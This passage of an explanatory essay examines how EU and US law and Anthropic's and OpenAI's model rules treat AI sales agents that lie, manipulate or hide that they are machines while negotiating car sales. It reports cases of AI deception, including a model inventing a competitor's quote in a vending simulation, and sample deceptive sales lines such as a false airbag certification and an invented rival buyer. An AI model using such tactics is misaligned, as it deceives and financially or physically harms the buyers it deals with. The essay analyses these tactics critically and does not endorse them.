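The prohibition applies only when someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This covers both the company that sells the agent and the dealer who runs it.

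For the EU AI Act's ban to apply, the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Despite the word "purposefully", the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A developer who rewarded an agent for high prices is therefore not excused just because they never asked for trickery. The airbag claim and the invented rival are plainly deceptive, and the one-owner line arguably is too.

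The technique must also have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behavior. In the wording published by the Future of Life Institute, it must do this by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", causing them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. This condition is met if a buyer would have walked away from an uncertified car, but not if they would have bought it anyway at the same price.

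Finally, the decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A recital, or explanatory passage before the Act's articles, mentions serious effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. Selling a family a car with faulty airbags could qualify because someone might die. Costing a newcomer $1,000 by lying about the lowest price probably would not, and an insult almost certainly would not.

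A regulator could argue that an agent that takes $1,000 from each of 5,000 buyers does significant harm, since the article also protects groups of people. That reading seems reasonable, but a dealer would answer that no member of the group suffered much. Under the same recital, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not, in themselves, harmful manipulation. The consumer directive will therefore apply to ordinary haggling far more often than the AI Act will, because the directive does not require significant harm.

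Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from people's age, disability or particular social or economic situation. A buyer who will lose their job without a car might be in such a situation. But this ban also applies only when the harm is significant, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent that politely charges desperate people a little more.

The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems and added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. It didn't add a ban on lying to customers.

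### Telling people they are talking to a machine

Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins. It makes an exception when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The exception might cover a chat window headed "automated assistant" but would not cover one headed "Dana from sales".

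The duty to tell people they are talking to a machine has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The Omnibus did delay a related duty under Article 50(2), which requires generated content to carry a mark that software can read. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that this delay never covered the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine, so a dealer can't use an agent's age as an excuse for not disclosing it.

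Article 50 requires the provider to ensure that buyers are told the seller is a machine. If a dealer buys a finished agent, the supplier is the provider, but a dealer who has one built and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider. The article does not require telling buyers that the agent was trained on thousands of simulated buyers and rewarded according to the price.

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is weaker. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California only if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The user must also aim to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A user who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable under this law.

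A Californian dealer whose agent posed as a person named Dana but described the car accurately could argue that it did not break this statute, because it deceived nobody about the content of its messages. The same agent would be unlawful under Article 50. Maine's 2025 law on chatbots in trade is closer to the European rule, since it requires notice whenever a reasonable consumer might take the chatbot for a person.

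### Who answers for what the agent writes?

A court can't fine a language model, as Evans and colleagues recognised, so responsibility has to fall on a person or company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay.

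Some American states have banned the same excuse by statute. Utah's 2024 AI law bars the defence that generative AI made the unlawful statement. Since January 2026, a company in California that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Fraud is still hard to prove because it requires knowledge. If a manager told the agent to describe the airbags as certified, the manager knew. If the agent invented the claim, perhaps nobody at the dealership knew about it until the buyer complained. Breach of warranty is then the buyer's better claim, because under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly all states have adopted for sales of goods, a seller's factual statement about the goods becomes a warranty if it forms part of the basis of the bargain, whatever the seller believed. Terms in the written contract can sometimes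 defeat that claim.

This makes the dealer responsible for an innocent mistake about the mileage as well as for a lie. That is sensible, because the dealer chose to let the agent speak and can check its claims against the records more easily than any buyer.

The company that made the model is harder to hold liable. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission issued an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed fake customer reviews, arguing that the company had given others the means to deceive. The commission set the order aside in December 2025. New European product liability rules, due on 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they cover harm such as injury and damaged property, so they won't help a buyer who only paid too much.

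### Anthropic's rules for the other side of the table

The companies that make the models distinguish between people the model works for and people it only deals with. When a buyer types into the chat window on a dealer's website, the buyer is the "user" and the dealer is the "operator" in Anthropic's terms or the "developer" in OpenAI's. If a buyer instead sends an agent to haggle with a human salesperson, the salesperson is a third party. The protection given to the person negotiating with the model can depend on whether that person is a user or a third party.

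Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that in a negotiation Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including through the white lies that most people accept. It may decline to reveal things, so it could refuse to discuss a dealer's lowest price, but it couldn't give a false one.

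Users also have protections that an operator can't remove. Claude should not manipulate them against their interests, and Anthropic lists false urgency, exploiting emotions and threats as examples. It should ignore instructions to demean them, and should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Its honesty standard also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. Under these rules, Claude should not follow a dealer's instructions to use the one-owner line, the four o'clock buyer or the insult.

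Anthropic says Claude should not follow an operator's instruction if that means withholding information from users in ways that damage their interests. This rule is hard to apply to a sale. Concealing the crash clearly damages the buyer's interests, but keeping the $18,000 limit secret also costs the buyer money. Anthropic expressly allows operators to have Claude keep certain information to itself, so Claude may presumably keep an ordinary bargaining secret but not hide a safety defect. It has to judge the cases in between.

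These honesty rules apply only to what Claude asserts. If a car salesperson asks Claude to draft "I can't go below $20,000" and sends it under their own name, Anthropic judges the request by the harm it could do, not by the honesty rules. That makes sense for a novelist or a researcher who needs someone else's lies written down, but the car buyer reads the same sentence whether it comes from Claude or the salesperson.

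### OpenAI lets the customer change the default

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a rule headed "Do not lie", which covers users, developers and third parties. By default, the model should not state falsehoods or deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. This forbids the one-owner line as well as the outright lies.

OpenAI's rule, unlike Anthropic's, is a default that a developer or user can override with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and wants to hide this. When a user asks about it, the approved answer is that Fred isn't sure. A dealer's instruction to "tell buyers you can't go below $20,000" would probably override the rule too, but "get the best price" would not.

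Even then, an instruction to lie about the airbags should fail, because the lie would be fraud and OpenAI doesn't let anyone override its rule against facilitating illicit behavior. Its usage policies may also forbid customers to mislead others with the model's output, a rule OpenAI would enforce through the customer's account rather than the model's behavior. The rule against abuse is also a default that explicit instructions can change, as when users ask for jokes at their own expense.

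The document also ranks the model's options when someone probes for confidential information. From best to worst, they are refusing to answer, lying by omission, lying outright and revealing the secret. OpenAI permits lying only to protect instructions explicitly marked as confidential, and expects such cases to be very rare. Even if a dealer marked the $18,000 limit as confidential, refusing to reveal it would rank above lying about it and would also protect the limit.

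A rule headed "Don't have an agenda" forbids psychological manipulation and selective emphasis, but only when the model is pursuing an agenda of its own. It therefore doesn't cover a selling agent that pursues the dealer's agenda. The document does include an example with a car sales bot, but the person behaving badly in it is a user who orders the bot to sell a car for $1.

These details come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly about teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own abilities. The summary of neither update mentions a change to the rule on lying.

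### Fiction and games

Anthropic and OpenAI both allow pretence. Anthropic calls a statement "performative" if both sides know that it doesn't express the speaker's own view, and exempts such statements from its honesty rules. Claude may therefore play a villain, or tell lies to a user who asks for them. OpenAI lets its models invent statistics for a user who is writing a satirical article, because that user has no reasonable expectation of truth.

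Neither exception mentions haggling. A dealer might try to extend OpenAI's exception to lies about price by arguing, like Kim and colleagues, that buyers don't expect the truth, but the dealer can't confirm what buyers expect. Poker and Diplomacy fit the exceptions much better. Anthropic defines deception as creating false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. People who play these games have consented to false beliefs about the other players' cards or plans.

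Developers' written rules don't guarantee that their models will follow them. Claude Fable 5 invented a competitor's quote in the vending simulation, months after Anthropic had published its constitution. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow these documents. Buyers also can't easily enforce the rules.

### The six sentences under each set of rules

The table assumes that a dealer's agent is writing to a consumer.

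| What the agent writes | American law | European law | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't go below $20,000." | Usually not fraud; possibly deceptive if buyers believe it | Uncertain under consumer law; too little harm for the AI Act | Forbidden | Forbidden unless explicitly instructed |
| "Our mechanics certified the airbags last month." | Unlawful | Unlawful, perhaps under the AI Act too | Forbidden | Forbidden |
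| "This car has had one owner." | Can be fraud or a deceptive practice | Unlawful if likely to mislead and affect the decision | Forbidden | Forbidden by default |
| "Another buyer is coming to see it at four." | Can be fraud or a deceptive practice | Unlawful if likely to affect the decision | Forbidden | Forbidden, even if instructed where it is fraud |
| "Anyone with half a brain would have signed by now." | Generally lawful | Probably lawful unless part of a wider pattern | Forbidden | Forbidden unless explicitly instructed |
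| "$20,500, take it or leave it." | Lawful | Lawful | Allowed if meant; doubtful as a bluff | Allowed if meant; doubtful as a bluff |

### Where law and ethics part

The law is most lenient when a seller lies about the lowest price it will accept. A buyer who believed this would probably lose a fraud case, although Sherwood would forbid the lie outright and even its defenders attach conditions that a public website can't easily meet. American law also offers little help to a buyer whom an agent has only insulted, or to one who offered an extra $300 out of sympathy for an agent that seemed to be working hard.

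Elsewhere the law is stricter than some of the ethical accounts. Carr would treat the imaginary rival as a move in the game, but a court may treat it as fraud. Berstler thinks lying is worse than misleading, all else equal, but fraud law and the European directive can punish a half-truth as they would a lie. Article 50 has no exception for low stakes, so a company that offered online Diplomacy in Europe would have to identify its AI players even if every customer enjoyed guessing which players were AIs. Cicero might have been exempt, because the Act excludes systems built solely for scientific research.

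Some of these differences are reasonable. Courts would struggle to establish the lowest price a human salesperson would have accepted on the day of a sale, because the salesperson can change it from one minute to the next. That reason is much weaker for an AI agent whose lowest price the dealer typed into a settings page, where an inspector could read it.
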